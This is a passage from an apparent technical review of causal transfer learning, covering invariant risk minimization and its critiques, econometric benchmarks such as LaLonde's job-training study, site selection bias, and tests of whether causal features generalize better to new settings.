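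"Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning" (Rojas-Carulla et al., 2018) weakens the covariate shift assumption, requiring only that the distribution of Y given some subset of the input variables stay the same across settings. The paper proves that the best prediction from such a subset has the smallest worst-case error among all new settings where the relation between the subset and Y still holds. Ignoring the remaining inputs is safest because they are useless or misleading in some of those settings.

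The worst case may be rare, so they also worked out average performance in an example where Y affects an extra input and the strength of that effect varies randomly between settings. If the strength averages zero, using only the stable inputs is at least as good on average as pooling everything. If it averages something else, the stable inputs are certain to do better on average only when the strength varies enough between settings.

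Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check from the training data whether the stable relation will hold in the new setting. They believe that any useful result about an unseen setting requires some assumption of this kind. When they have some labelled cases from the new setting, they also use the other inputs, treating them as missing from the older settings and filling them in with a standard missing-data method. They offer no guarantee for this method.

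*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) addresses the case where the new setting has measurements of the other variables but not of the outcome. The method treats all the settings as results of different interventions on one system. The analyst does not need to know the causal diagram, the kind of interventions, or which variables they affected.

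Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria followed Pearl and Bareinboim more closely. Their graph surgery estimator, in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018), starts from a selection diagram and needs no data from the new setting. Suppose hospitals differ in how they decide who gets a drug. A model that uses the drug as an ordinary input will learn the prescribing habits of the hospitals it was trained on, but a model that omits the drug loses information about its effect. The estimator instead predicts the outcome from P(y|do(drug), other inputs), which does not depend on prescribing habits. This works only if the analyst can identify that quantity from the training data. The paper tests the estimator on simulated data with a known diagram and on real data whose true diagram is unknown.

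### Invariant risk minimization

Searching through subsets of the input variables makes little sense for images, where the variables are pixels. In a standard illustration, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It then fails to recognize cows at the beach. The features that should stay stable are shapes, and no subset of pixels corresponds to a shape. A causal diagram of the pixels would not help either.

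Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the features themselves. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, which turns each input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average loss in setting e, the objective is to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over the training settings, subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every one of them.

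If grass predicts cows more strongly in one country than in another, the best classifier that uses the background will differ between the two countries, so the background cannot be used as a feature.

This problem is hard to solve because each setting's constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

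The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that setting. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, the pooled regression fails this check because shrinking its predictions a little would reduce the error where v = 10, and stretching them would reduce it where v = 20. When the settings differ only in v, the only linear predictors that pass in both are X₁ itself and one that always predicts zero, so IRM chooses X₁. IRM succeeds where invariant causal prediction fails because it allows the noise to vary and requires only the average of Y, given the features, to be stable.

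Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a task where a network has to tell images of low digits from images of high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels and coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test setting.

| | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in test setting |
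| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The comparison gives IRMv1 an advantage. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that its hyperparameters, including λ, were chosen by a search that used accuracy in the test setting. An analyst facing a new setting could not do this, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ without it.

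### How many settings does it take?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear representation stable across enough training settings is stable across all settings. For d inputs and a representation with r independent features, their theorem requires about d − r + d/r training settings. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 settings. They called the theorem pessimistic because two or three settings were enough in their experiments. They also said they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

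Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training settings IRM needs in a simple classification model. In this model, some features have the same relation to the label in every setting, while the relation of others, called environmental features, varies. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more training settings than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss relies on environmental features. Under some further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features can perform better in training than the stable one and still satisfy IRM's constraint.

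A combination of features can be stable across the training settings by coincidence and fail in a new one. Suppose a photograph's greenness and brightness both vary with the animal in it, and both have the same noise in every setting. On average, cows score 1 for greenness and 3 for brightness in the first setting, and 3 and 1 in the second. Camels have the opposite scores, −1 and −3, then −3 and −1. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both settings. In a third setting where cows average −1 on both features, their sum would average −2, which wrongly indicates a camel. Training on a third setting would usually have exposed the coincidence, but with a third environmental feature, another combination could be stable by coincidence across all three settings.

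The result is worse for nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because hardly any training cases fall outside that region. But it can be wrong more than 97% of the time in a sufficiently different setting where the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed. Training on enough settings to cover all the possibilities would prevent this, but ordinary training would then do about as well.

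The construction proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM barely penalizes it, but not that training a real network would find it.

### When the practical version picks the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more settings of the same kind do not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two clues about a label that is either 1 or −1. The digit clue is wrong 10% of the time everywhere. The colour clue is wrong 20% of the time in one training setting, 25% in the other and 90% in the new setting. The table gives the loss, which is half the average squared error:

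| Predictor | First training setting | Second training setting | New setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit clue only (the exact IRM solution) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier, the basis of IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version of IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Its condition covers only the effect of scaling all the predictions together, so overconfident predictions for some images can cancel out overcautious ones for others. Exact IRM requires images with the same prediction to have the same average label in every setting. Adding more training settings does not change the result if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them.

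All three trained predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, because each follows the digit clue when the two clues disagree. They differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, although the theory had implied it would do worse.

They also showed that exact IRM can choose badly when two predictors are both stable. In their example, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every setting, and the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the training settings all come from the lower end of that range, IRM selects the second predictor, even though its loss is higher than the first's in some other settings. Small differences between settings due to sampling error can also leave only one predictor that satisfies the constraint, which always predicts zero.

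Some of the replies concede the point. Arjovsky and colleagues had already asked in 2019 whether unstable predictors could go undetected by a linear classifier, and Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, contributed to Kamath and colleagues' analysis of how this happens. Other replies give conditions under which IRM works. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that under certain conditions a solution to the exact problem minimises the worst-case loss over all settings. The counterexamples don't contradict this theorem, because they violate such conditions or concern the practical version of IRM. Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two training settings are enough to identify all the stable predictors, if inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the probabilities vary analytically (a strict form of smoothness)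 from setting to setting.

Researchers have also modified IRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the nested optimisation with a game in which each setting has its own classifier, and reports similar or better accuracy with less variation between runs. For cases where analysts do not know how to divide their data into settings, *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a 2022 method that learns the division from auxiliary information. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) attribute many of IRM's failures to penalties that work poorly when the settings are too alike or the network is very large. They propose simulating larger shifts during training, but acknowledge that IRM methods often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

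### What remains of transportability theory

The invariance methods also assume that settings share some mechanisms and differ in others. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe adding a variable for the setting to the causal diagram, with arrows into whatever changes. This variable plays the same role as the S-nodes in a selection diagram, and the rule against intervening on the outcome Y corresponds to leaving out the S-node on Y. Subbaswamy and colleagues also kept the diagram, and *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (2021) cites both lines of work. Arjovsky and colleagues cite Pearl's book on causality but none of the transportability papers.

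IRM does not use a selection diagram, and most of these methods aim to predict an outcome instead of estimating the effect of an action. They also cannot prove that no answer exists. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm stops when the assumptions do not determine an effect, but IRMv1 always returns a predictor, even from two nearly identical settings. A selection diagram lists possible differences between settings, which gives critics more to dispute than a claim that a relation has been stable so far.

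Schölkopf and colleagues went beyond transportability because they considered it too narrow for the kinds of invariance they had in mind. Transportability expresses a shared mechanism as an unchanged conditional distribution, but a function can stay the same while the noise around it changes. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the variance of Y given X₁ differs between settings, so a selection diagram would need an S-node on Y. The researcher would then have no reason to carry over anything about how Y depends on X₁, even though the coefficient is 1 in every setting.

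## Do corrections for selection match later experiments?

Every correction described so far gives the right answer if its assumptions are true, but researchers cannot tell from the biased sample whether they are. One check is to compare the corrected estimate with the result of a randomised experiment on the same people. If the two match, the assumptions may have been close enough. Labour economists began to run such checks in the 1980s. Later researchers used experiments in some places to predict the effect in a new place, then compared the prediction with the result of an experiment there.

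### A job-training programme as the benchmark

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered jobs to Americans who had little chance of finding work. The women were long-term welfare recipients, and the men were former addicts, former offenders or school dropouts. The programme randomly assigned qualified applicants to a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months or to a control group that got nothing.

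LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used this experiment to test the methods economists relied on when they had no experiment. After the programme, trainees earned more per year than the control group, by $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then set the control group aside and replaced it with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). A method that corrects for selection should still give about the same effect. The table shows the estimated effect on yearly earnings, in dollars:

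| Method | Women, PSID | Women, CPS | Men, PSID | Men, CPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | 851 | 851 | 886 | 886 |
| Simple difference in earnings | −3,357 | −3,363 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −2,143 | −2,650 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | 3,097 | 3,578 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything measured, including 1975 earnings | 2,097 | 1,041 | −1,228 | −805 |
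| Heckman's two-step method | 1,129 to 1,747 | 439 to 1,102 | −1,333 to −667 | −22 to 213 |

The simple differences are large and negative because the surveys mostly covered people with ordinary jobs. Men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removed only about half of the gap for men.

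The fourth row uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's earnings grew. This method overstates the effect if people enter training after an unusually bad year, because their earnings would have recovered anyway. LaLonde found such a dip in earnings before the programme.

The two-step method usually came closer to the experimental result than regression did, but its estimates depended on the exclusion restriction, meaning which variables LaLonde left out of the earnings equation. He tried leaving out different combinations of marital status, place of residence, earlier employment, welfare status and number of children, and the estimates for women ranged from $439 to $1,747. LaLonde concluded that the method did no worse than regression and might do better, but that it could leave an economist with a wide range of imprecise estimates.

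The benchmark was also imprecise. The men's effect had a standard error of $476, so its 95% confidence interval ran from about −$50 to $1,800. That range includes the two-step estimate of $213 but clearly excludes −$8,067. Some participants could not be found for later interviews, but LaLonde judged that any resulting bias was probably small.

### Can a test pick out the right estimate?

An economist would have discounted some rows of that table. Training cannot change what people earned before it began, so a method that finds an "effect" on 1975 earnings has failed to make the groups comparable. Researchers now call checking for such an effect a placebo test.

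In LaLonde's data, the test sometimes rejected a good estimate or accepted a bad one. One comparison group consisted of women in the PSID who were on welfare in 1975. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, it gave an effect of $870, which was almost exactly right. An economist using the test would have rejected this estimate, because the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings. A narrower group, the 118 of these women who were not working when surveyed in 1976, passed the test as well as the real control group did, but its estimate was about $2,100 too high.

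Heckman and Hotz (1989) reanalysed data from the programme in *Choosing Among Alternative Nonexperimental Methods For Estimating The Impact Of Social Programs* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They reported that simple tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment. If that held generally, economists could keep using non-experimental methods as long as they tested them first.

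*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains why this reply had limited influence. Tests can rule out very poor estimators, but several others may fit the earlier data reasonably well while relying on different assumptions, with no clear way to choose among them using the tests. However, LaLonde had acknowledged that the public data contained only one calendar year of earnings before training. With more years, some untried methods might have worked, and the tests might have identified them.

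### Matching and the choice of sample

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much more accurate estimates of the same programme's effect. They used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled the trainees. They also restricted the sample to men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794, about twice the effect in LaLonde's full male sample, and the matched estimates came close to it.

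Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that matching estimates changed a great deal with the choice of variables and sample. The best-performing estimator combined matching with difference-in-differences. They attributed its success to removing differences that stay constant over time between the trainees and the survey members, who lived in different places and whose earnings were measured differently. Some of what looked like selection bias may therefore have come from mismatched labour markets and questionnaires, which a model of who enters training would not correct.

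Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had reused propensity score models built for one sample on other samples, where they left the groups unbalanced. Dehejia fitted a new model for each sample, then deliberately tried the models built for the others:

| Sample of men | Experiment | Matching with a model fitted to the sample | Matching with models fitted to other samples |
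| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaLonde's, 297 trainees | $886 | $863 and $880 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's, 185 trainees | $1,794 | $1,589 and $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's, 108 trainees | $2,717 | $2,705 and $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

Dehejia's argument rests on the last column, although the third makes matching look very successful. A careful researcher without an experiment would notice that the estimates for the first and third samples are unstable, and would not trust them. On this view, matching works in some circumstances and shows signs of being unreliable in others. Dehejia thought matching needed at least two years of earnings data from before training.

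The agreement in the third column is also too close to be a fair measure of accuracy. Four of the six estimates came within $25 of the experimental estimate, yet their standard errors ranged from $817 to $1,474. Dehejia chose the models by checking whether they balanced the measured characteristics, without using the outcomes, so some of this agreement must be luck.

### Newer methods on the same data

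Imbens and Xu reanalyzed these data with ten estimators, several of which use machine learning. They first removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. In Dehejia and Wahba's sample with CPS comparisons, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the experimental effect for the people who remained. With PSID comparisons, the experimental effect was $306. All the estimates were negative, but they were too imprecise to be statistically distinguishable from the experimental effect.

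They then ran the placebo test, comparing 1975 earnings after adjusting for 1974 earnings and other characteristics. The experimental groups showed almost no difference. Every non-experimental estimator found a large negative "effect", even in the CPS data, where the main estimates had looked good. Imbens and Xu suspect that the success with the CPS data has given researchers false confidence.

The placebo test is stricter than the main analysis in one respect, because it cannot adjust for 1975 earnings, which are its outcome. A failure might therefore only mean that those earnings are an important confounder. But in LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern methods also disagreed with the experiment, though they agreed fairly well with one another. They all estimated the difference in earnings that remained after adjusting for measured characteristics, and that difference did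 not match the effect of training.

Effects within groups were harder to recover than averages. In the CPS data, a method whose average estimate was close to the experiment's gave estimates for different kinds of trainee that ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experiment's ranged from −$236 to $3,817. This matters for transportability because the reweighting formula uses the effect in each group, and errors that cancel in the original average may no longer cancel when the mix of people changes.

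Non-experimental methods have done better where researchers knew how people were selected. In three programmes where a cut-off score decided who took part, estimates for people near the cut-off were close to those from experiments. In three others, matching whole groups on earlier scores also reproduced the experimental results, especially when the groups came from the same area. Imbens and Xu also describe a study of how lottery prizes affected winners' later earnings. The study had six years of earlier earnings data for each player, and it passes the placebo test.

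### Early sites and later sites

LaLonde tested whether researchers could correct for who entered a programme. A different kind of selection determines which places run an experiment. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied this kind with an unusually large set of trials.

The company Opower worked with electricity utilities to mail households a report that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of the reports had covered 8.6 million American households. Allcott used data from the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences in household characteristics.

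The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports had put the typical saving at about 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of that figure. In a national programme, the error would equal electricity worth $560 million to $920 million at retail prices.

Allcott traced the error to several causes:

- Utilities started with customers who used a lot of energy and responded more strongly, then expanded to others.
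- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more.
- Utilities owned by investors tended to join later and had smaller effects, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to them.

Environmentalism caused bias here because it both changed the effect and was more common in the early sites, as in the formula of Asiaee and colleagues.

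The trials were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The treatment was also much the same everywhere, so most of the failure probably came from the selection of customers and sites. This evidence covers only one product in one country. Allcott thought that even all 111 trials might not support an unbiased prediction for the whole United States, because the sites differed in ways nobody had measured.

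These results bear on the argument between Campbell and Cronbach. For the energy reports, Allcott found that extrapolating from trials at other sites was more informative than a non-experimental estimate from the same site. Selection into the programme within a site caused more bias than selection of the sites. Cronbach's side might instead prefer a flawed study in the right place to a sound experiment somewhere else.

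### Two medical cases

Cole and Stuart reweighted an HIV trial by age, sex and race to match the infected population of 2006. The trial compared a powerful combination of drugs with a largely ineffective one. Patients on the better treatment developed AIDS or died at 0.51 times the rate of the others. Reweighting raised this ratio to 0.57, and the upper end of its confidence interval reached 1, which would mean no benefit.

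Nobody can say whether 0.57 was closer to the truth than 0.51, because no one repeated the trial in the 2006 population, and by then it would have been unethical to give patients the weaker treatment. The study shows how much adjusting for three measured characteristics could change the result, but it does not test whether those three were enough.

Later records provide more of a check on trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s that admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled. In 1998, Wennberg and colleagues used administrative records to show that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been better.

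Sicker patients may account for part of that difference, since nobody randomly assigned patients to hospitals. But if less practised surgeons were the reason, reweighting the trial patients by age or illness would not have corrected the prediction, because the operation itself was riskier outside the trials.

### When someone else delivers the treatment

A trial of contract teachers in Kenya, by Tessa Bold, Justin Sandefur and colleagues, separates these two explanations much better. In earlier trials run by charities, extra teachers on short-term contracts had raised pupils' test scores. The Kenyan government planned to hire such teachers nationwide. The researchers randomly assigned 192 schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one through the government, or none.

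Pupils' scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity ran the programme, but did not rise where the government ran it. Schools were randomly assigned to the two versions, so differences between the schools cannot explain the gap, except through random variation. The contracts were the same on paper, and measured differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The researchers pointed to delays in running the programme and to opposition from teachers' unions and officials, which changed what the contracts meant in practice.

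No weighting of schools or pupils would have predicted the government's result from the charity's. A researcher using a selection diagram would have needed an S-node on how the programme was delivered, and then data on delivery by the government. The trial covers one programme and one government, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) gathered results from 635 studies of 20 kinds of development programme. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even among studies of similar size. This fits the Kenyan result, but governments may also work in harder places or with different people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who runs the programme.

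Vivalt also found that, for a typical combination of programme and outcome, a prediction based on other studies got the sign of a new result right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the effects were close to zero, where sampling error alone can flip the sign, so this figure understates how well the true effects generalise. The predictions were also simple extrapolations, without a full correction for differences between the populations.

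### Predicting from one country to another

Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is close to random, researchers can use an ordinary census to estimate how having two boys or two girls first affects family size and mothers' work. In *From Local to Global*, Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii repeated this natural experiment with more than 100 censuses from around the world, and used the results from some countries and years to predict the results in others.

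Predictions were more accurate between places that were close together, had similar levels of education and women's employment, and held their censuses in similar years. Differences between countries mattered more than the measured characteristics of individual mothers. Choosing a similar country as the source reduced the error substantially, but pooling more countries did not bring it towards zero.

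Poor delivery of the treatment cannot explain the remaining errors, which makes this a cleaner test of transport than most. But having two boys may mean different things to parents in different countries, for example where families strongly prefer sons. The study is also large but concerns one very specific treatment, and a method for choosing similar countries could work well for family size but badly for bank loans.

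For the microcredit trials, Boyarsky and colleagues reported a far wider range for Morocco than for Bosnia. They also compared each country's lending conditions with the average of the other six countries, and measured how much of the difference lay outside the combinations of conditions that those six could inform. The share was 89% for Morocco and 46% for Bosnia. A researcher can calculate this share before seeing any results from the new country, so it could serve as an early warning.

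### Registering predictions before the experiment

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers could have known the right answer when they chose their methods. LaLonde's benchmark had been public for over a decade when Dehejia and Wahba began matching. Boyarsky and colleagues consulted the hidden country's result only after making their prediction, but the seven trials had already been published. Knowing the answer could affect even honest work, because researchers naturally look for a mistake when a result seems strange and may stop looking once they get the one they expected.

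A better test would require researchers to register their predictions before the target experiment starts. Advocates of selection models, weights, bounds and selection diagrams would each get the same earlier trials and background data on the new place, then submit an estimate, a range and their assumptions. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, already collects researchers' forecasts of results before anyone knows them, and it could also collect predictions from these formal methods.

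The experiment would have to be much larger than the one LaLonde used, which had a standard error of $476 and could barely distinguish an effect of $886 from zero. Halving that error would take about four times as many men, or roughly 2,900. Testing methods that report ranges would also require many target sites, because a single result cannot show whether 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time.

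The design could also separate unmeasured selection from changes in delivery, as the Kenyan trial did. Suppose a charity's programme raises scores by 10 points in one region, and reweighting predicts a gain of 8 points in another. Researchers randomly assign schools in the second region to the charity, the government or a control group, and find gains of 7 points with the charity and 3 with the government. Leaving chance aside, the charity's gain was 1 point below the prediction because the regions differed in ways the weights missed, and the government's gain was another 4 points lower because the government ran the programme instead of the charity.

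The places that take part would need to be a random selection of those that might adopt the treatment, which is hard to arrange. When evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 sites in the 1980s, only 16 agreed to a trial, and those had too few participants to show whether effects differed between sites. If researchers test predictions only at willing sites, a method could do well at all of them and still make the kind of error that Allcott found.

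## Do causal or invariant predictors hold up better in new settings?

The tests in the previous section concerned the effects of actions, but many users of machine learning only want predictions, such as which patients will return to hospital. They want those predictions to stay accurate when the model is used in another hospital or state. In most experiments, models that rely on the causes of the outcome, or on relations that are stable across settings, have done no better after such a move than models trained on all available variables, and often worse, although in theory they should do best.

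### The theoretical case

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that a stable predictor has the smallest worst-case error across settings where its relation to the outcome still holds. A predictor built on causes is stable if the data include every direct cause of the outcome and the settings differ only through interventions on the inputs.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with many shifts. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximise some utility, and its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. They proved that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its decisions alone.

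A small example shows how the proof works. An engineer who cannot inspect a part replaces it if it is more likely than not to be faulty. Parts fail 20% of the time with coolant and 40% without it. Suppose somebody fits faulty parts in a share p of the machines and puts coolant in the rest. The chance of a fault is then p + (1 − p) × 0.2, which passes 50% when p reaches 37.5%. If the rest have no coolant, the chance passes 50% when p reaches 16.7%. An onlooker who sees the engineer's decision change at these two values of p can calculate the 20% and 40% failure rates, and so learn that coolant reduces faults. The engineer's decisions therefore reveal this information, so an engineer who always decides correctly must have had it.

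The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for its utility. This covers prediction but not, for example, a robot that moves things around.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent does well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value.
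- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, where a variable affects the outcome but never the expected utility.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told. The reconstructed model is exact when regret is zero, and its errors are proportionally small when regret is small, though it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps, but the result does not apply to agents that care only about immediate results.

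The theorem gives limited guidance on choosing a predictor. Two hospitals or states never differ by every possible intervention, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to need only part of the causal model. They also note that selection bias is not naturally described as an intervention. Having a causal model is also different from using only causes as inputs, since a doctor who knows that infection causes fever will still use fever to diagnose infection.

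### Fair tuning removed most of the advantage

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several settings and predicting in a new one, but they had tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training on the pooled data and invariant risk minimization (IRM), on seven image datasets using a testbed called DomainBed. The study held out one setting at a time, tried 20 random hyperparameter choices per method, and repeated everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

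The table shows accuracy in the hidden settings:

| | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the other seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned on the training settings, average of all datasets | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Tuned on the training settings, Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Tuned on the hidden setting, average of all datasets | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Tuned on the hidden setting, Colored MNIST | 58.5% | 70.2% | 63.4% |

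Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they tuned the methods. IRM had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when they tuned it with data from the hidden setting, as its inventors had. They also found that ordinary training beat the best published results on four of the datasets, which they attributed to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. They acknowledged that the other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

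Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes between settings. In the other six, the style or viewpoint changes, but a sketch and a photograph of a dog both have the label "dog". So these six hardly test the situation IRM was designed for.

### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared sets of input features rather than training methods. They used 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about people, hospitals and colleges, most of them from Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). For each task, they used the research literature to sort the features into nested sets. For diabetes, the causal set contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The larger "arguably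 causal" set added features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and a consequence of diabetes. The full set also included likely effects, such as high blood pressure.

They trained about 42,000 models and found that:

- models with all features had the highest accuracy in both old and new settings in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error
- accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks
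- adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that had such effects
- IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models on the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks where they could run
- invariant causal prediction, the algorithm of Peters and colleagues, reported any causes at all in only one of six tasks.

The result for the strict causal set is less surprising than it looks, because a comparison like this largely measures how much information the model has. For predicting deaths in hospital, that set contained 5 of the 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

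The arguably causal set is a better test, and there the differences are small. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on tabular data with the same three sets. Average accuracy in new settings was:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
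| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Reddy and colleagues averaged over random hyperparameters instead of tuning each method, so the low figures for IRM don't show how well it can perform when tuned. But with the two ordinary methods, dropping the features that were clearly not causes made little difference.

### Which part of the distribution changes?

Weighting for covariate shift assumes that P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured which change was responsible when models lost accuracy. They trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. They then reweighted both datasets to the same mix of cases, so any remaining loss of accuracy had to come from a change in P(y|x).

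In at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or years where performance fell by more than 8 percentage points, a change in P(y|x) accounted for most of the drop. For example, a model that predicted incomes in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a change in P(y|x). By contrast, a model of public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from a change in P(y|x). These results come from a few datasets and mostly compare places, so they may not hold for tabular data in general.

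Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using 7,650 pairs in three tabular datasets. They contrasted tables with images, where P(x) changes more. An image usually contains everything needed to label it, whereas a table of incomes omits the local cost of living and many other factors. If an omitted variable differs between places, P(y|x) can change even when every column in x is a true cause of y.

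A change in P(y|x) can lower a model's accuracy without making any other predictor better, which may explain why models with all features did so well even though P(y|x) often changes. Suppose 90% of people with certain characteristics earn over $50,000 in one state and 60% do in another. A model that predicts the higher income for all of them is less accurate in the second state, but its prediction is still the best one available in both. Similarly, Liu and colleagues compared demographic groups in five widely used datasets and found that models trained on the largest group made only slightly more errors in the smallest group than models trained on the smallest group's own data.

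### Were the shifts too mild?

Nastl and Hardt did not think their results contradicted the theory. They thought that its assumptions rarely hold in such data, and their simulations confirmed that causal features win only when the shift is strong. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, give a simple version:

y = ax + s × r + noise

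Here x is a cause, r is a feature that predicts y without causing it, and s is the strength of that link. Let s be 1 in training. If r and the noise are independent of x and of each other, and both have variance 1, then in a new setting the average squared error is 1 + s² for a model that uses only x and 1 + (1 − s)² for one that uses both:

| s in the new setting | Cause only | Both features |
| --- | --- | --- |
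| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

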